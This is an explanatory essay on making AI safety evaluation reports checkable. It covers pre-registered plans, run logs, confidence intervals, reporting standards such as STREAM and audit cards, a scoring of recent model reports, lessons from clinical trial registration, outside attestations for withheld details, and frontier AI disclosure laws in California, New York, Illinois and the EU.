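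## Write a report that others can check

An author can prevent most of these faults by doing the work in the right order. The order matters because some faults can't be fixed later. A team can't set a threshold in advance once it has the scores, or count abandoned runs it didn't record. The steps are the same for a developer and an outside evaluator.

1. Before testing, write down the claim, the measure, the threshold and the result that would refute the claim. Date this plan, and publish it or give a copy to someone outside the organization.
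2. Log every run as it happens, including pilots, crashes and runs that someone stopped early. If the team discards a run, the log should give the reason.
3. Beside each result, give the snapshot, safeguards, tools, effort setting and number of attempts.
4. Account for every planned test. If the plan lists 12 tests, the report might give nine results, withhold two for stated reasons and explain why the team never ran the last one.
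5. Give a confidence interval for every result that supports a claim, with the number of questions, runs or people behind it.
6. Ask someone outside the team to compare each sentence of the summary with the tables, early enough to change the summary before release.
7. Date each correction, give the old and new figures, and state whether any conclusion changes.

Developers may object to the first step because they weigh many kinds of evidence and don't want one score to bind them. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask developers only to publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk than expected. They also think developers should revise their interpretations as they learn more. Halden could write that it will treat its chatbot as dangerous if the chatbot beats the average expert on three of five tests, unless a trial with novices shows otherwise. If Halden later departs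 from that rule, it will have to explain why, and readers can judge the explanation.

A developer that can't publish its plan before testing can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short string computed from the file. Changing one word of the plan would change the string, so anyone who sees the plan later can confirm it is the original. Halden could still cheat by hashing ten plans with different thresholds and later revealing only the convenient one. It should therefore post its hashes publicly, where ten of them would look suspicious.

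### What the reporting standards add

Several groups have turned parts of this advice into standards. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, is the most detailed, but it covers only tests made up of questions about chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives (for human and automated graders, for example), so about 23 apply to a typical test. A few cover facts that outsiders could hardly guess, such as how long the developer had to interpret the results before release and whether there were notable disagreements about them. STREAM measures how well a developer describes a test, so a report on a poor test can still get full marks.

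Audit cards record the circumstances of an evaluation. Staufer and colleagues want evaluators to report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They also suggest stating when the findings will become obsolete, for example after substantial further training. They scored 20 reports from 0 to 2 on each topic. Limitations had the highest average (1.30), while access and resources averaged only 0.35. A weak evaluation can still score well if its report is candid. For example, an evaluator that admitted it had no outside review, and justified this, would get the full 2 points for review.

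*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card that lists the languages and types of input an evaluator tested, then each benchmark with its score, metric and prompting method. A card makes gaps easy to see. For example, the paper's sample card for the model Qwen3-4B-Base has nothing under safety tests or outside risk assessments. The card for another model, OLMo 2, gives a single safety score of 80.6 with no metric, so a reader can't tell what the number measures. The paper also recommends that developers publish a way to challenge a claim, with a form, a responsible team and a timetable for replies. Without such a process, an outsider who finds an error may not know whom to tell, and the developer may never correct it.

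Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built *Evaluation Cards*, an online tool that collects results from public sources. They did so partly because developers have not widely adopted forms that they must fill in by hand. The tool flags missing settings, shows who reported each score, and compares scores from different sources. It also traces each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For example, it shows that GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on a version called MATH-500.

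Government institutes have written more general guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One of the network's posts, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, hosted by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the system and its settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Its example of uncertainty is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The guidance applies to every kind of evaluation, but it has no scoring system, so it is harder to use than STREAM for grading a report.

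### How existing reports measure up

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from that spring against STREAM. For each test, they counted how many applicable criteria the report met at least partly.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
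| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Developers could improve these scores just by copying one another's reporting practices. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one report contained some of the information, and for eight of those, at least one report contained all of it. Google, for example, gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

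Google's chart did not include human scores, so readers could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat human experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison on the virology test favors the model, because the experts had taken a harder version.

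None of the three reports included a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or specified concrete results that would have overturned its conclusions. Developers may leave out sample questions for security reasons, but they can publish one with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier study.

The comparison has limits. Reed and his two co-authors all helped to write STREAM, although they sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalizing them. The criteria also count equally, so omitting the number of questions lowers a report's score as much as omitting what would refute its conclusion. And because the developers published all three reports before STREAM existed, the scores provide a baseline but can't show whether the standard has improved anything.

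Ghosh and colleagues' study was much broader but less detailed, covering 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. In these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

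Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all such pairs. Scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporting parties, but in 51.9% of the 181 groups of results from more than one organization. Ghosh and colleagues give only the higher figure in their introduction, so a reader who stopped there would think that disagreement was the norm. Some of the disagreements may be due to chance, because the tool applies the same threshold to small and large tests.

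Their figure for benchmark documentation needs more caution. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the fields in their scheme filled in, but the tool had a matching descriptive record for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Many of the blanks may therefore be information that the benchmarks' makers published but the tool didn't collect.

### Whether registration changes results

Medical researchers have decades of experience with rules like these. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later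 trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publication, which meant declaring the main outcome in advance.

Registration began for all the trials at about the same time, so the study can't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which made it harder for a new treatment to add a benefit. The NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found other explanations less convincing. Tougher comparisons can't account for the fall, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones compared the treatment with a placebo. A shortage of promising new drugs is also an unlikely explanation, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied. Kaplan and Irvin conclude that registration was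 the factor most strongly associated with the fall, but that they can't call it the cause.

The paper's best evidence comes from the later trials. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If they had been free to feature that measure, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported a success, close to the earlier 57%. This shows that registration removed an opportunity to feature a favorable measure, but not that the earlier researchers had used it. Deaths from any cause would be a useful check, because researchers can't easily redefine death. Five earlier trials and at most one later trial found fewer deaths, but these numbers are too small to settle the question.

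If advance plans have a similar effect in AI, reassuring results should become rarer, because developers will have fewer chances to choose a favorable measure or threshold. But in medicine, the law required registration for many trials, and major journals refused to publish unregistered ones. Even so, most trials in the COMPare study had undeclared changes to their outcomes, and the public learned of this only because researchers compared the articles with the plans.

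A template that nobody enforces can still help developers that already want to be open, because it saves them from working out what to include. But a developer with an awkward result can leave that field blank or ignore the template. A standard like STREAM can change that developer's behavior only if someone checks reports against it and publishes the gaps, and someone the developer depends on, such as a large customer or a regulator, insists on a complete report.

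### How an outsider can vouch for secret evidence

The international guidance on ISED's site lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to keep from the public: questions with dangerous content, ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and test questions that could leak into training data. It also distinguishes between three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more under controls, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who withhold questions can still describe how they wrote and checked them, and provide invented examples.

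Withheld details leave a gap in the argument, which McCaslin and colleagues propose filling with an attestation from an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer shows the details to that body and prints its attestation in the report. When Reed and colleagues scored reports, they counted a detail withheld for security as reported if there was such an attestation.

The value of an attestation depends on how specific it is. "An outside body has reviewed our methods" could describe a month's work or a phone call. A more useful statement about Halden's virology test might read:

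> On 12 May we read all 200 questions, the prompts and the log of runs. We graded the chatbot's answers to 40 randomly chosen questions and agreed with Halden's grades on 38. The published score matches the log. We did not check the human experts' scores. Halden did not pay us and could not edit this statement.

The outsider needs to see the plan and the log as well as the secret questions. Without the plan and the log, it can confirm that the published score is correct but not that Halden ran the test only once. The outsider should also choose the sample of answers itself, since Halden could pick 40 it knows were graded correctly.

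### What the law requires

By late 2026, three American states had passed laws on safety reporting by the largest AI developers, and the European Union had its own rules.

| Law | Main duty for safety reports | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
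| New York RAISE Act | Publish a report with each new frontier model, and make no materially false or misleading statements in required disclosures | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo a yearly independent audit, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | January 1, 2028, for audits | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
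| EU AI Act | Evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and test them adversarially | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that a system card can satisfy this duty. But a summary can comply without including confidence intervals, failed runs or a threshold set in advance.

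The ban on misleading statements could reach further, because a statement can mislead even if every word is true. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the ban does not cover a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Under that wording, both conditions must hold, so a team that sincerely dismissed its one bad result without asking whether the good ones had the same fault could still be in violation if doing so was unreasonable. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the team intended to deceive.

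The ban is also narrow. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A misleading claim about social bias or about conversations on self-harm would usually fall outside it. The ban covers all frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to large ones, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists late changes that weakened the bill, including the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a developer with annual revenue just above $500 million, the reduced maximum is about 0.2% of that revenue.

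SB 53 has a useful rule on secrecy. A developer may redact trade secrets and details that would threaten security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the reason was genuine.

New York's legislators also weakened their law, cutting the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In New York and Illinois, as in California, only the attorney general can seek penalties under these laws, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

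Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models, and the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and that audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI auditing still has few accepted standards, so documents like STREAM and audit cards could influence what auditors look for. The audits mainly check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework, so an auditor would have little to check if Halden's framework said only that its models must pose "no meaningful risk".

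In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a report before releasing a model, with their risk assessment and their reasons for releasing it. They must publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may see much stronger evidence than the public does. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

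### One finding, rewritten

Suppose Halden's next report contains this paragraph:

> Internal and external experts tested the chatbot extensively for biological risk. It performed below expert level, and we found no significant uplift for novices. We are confident that it is safe to release.

A reader can't check any of it. Halden doesn't define the risk, identify the snapshot, or give a single number. Here is a version that a reader could check:

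> We claim that the chatbot raises biology graduates' chance of growing a harmless stand-in virus within eight weeks by less than five percentage points, compared with a search engine. We published this margin on 2 March, before the trial, and would have withdrawn the claim if the 95% confidence interval had reached five points. Participants used snapshot H7, which went on sale on 1 June, with web search on and the biology filter off. Of the 400 people in each group, 28 succeeded with the chatbot (7.0%) and 24 without it (6.0%), a difference of 1.0 point with an interval of −2.5 to 4.5. We counted people who dropped out as failures. We ran all five knowledge tests in our plan, and the chatbot scored below the average expert on four and above on the fifth, virology troubleshooting. We are withholding the troubleshooting questions because they describe how to fix failed experiments. An outside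 laboratory has checked them and our log of runs, and its signed statement is in the appendix. Our results do not cover trained virologists, longer projects or later versions of the chatbot.

A reader can recalculate the interval from the four counts, compare the margin with the plan of 2 March, and check whether customers still get snapshot H7. The summary on page 1 could be much shorter: "In an eight-week trial, the chatbot raised novices' success rate by less than five percentage points. It beat the average expert on one of five knowledge tests."

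Critics could still reject the margin, because the results don't rule out a rise of 4.5 points, or 75% more successful novices.
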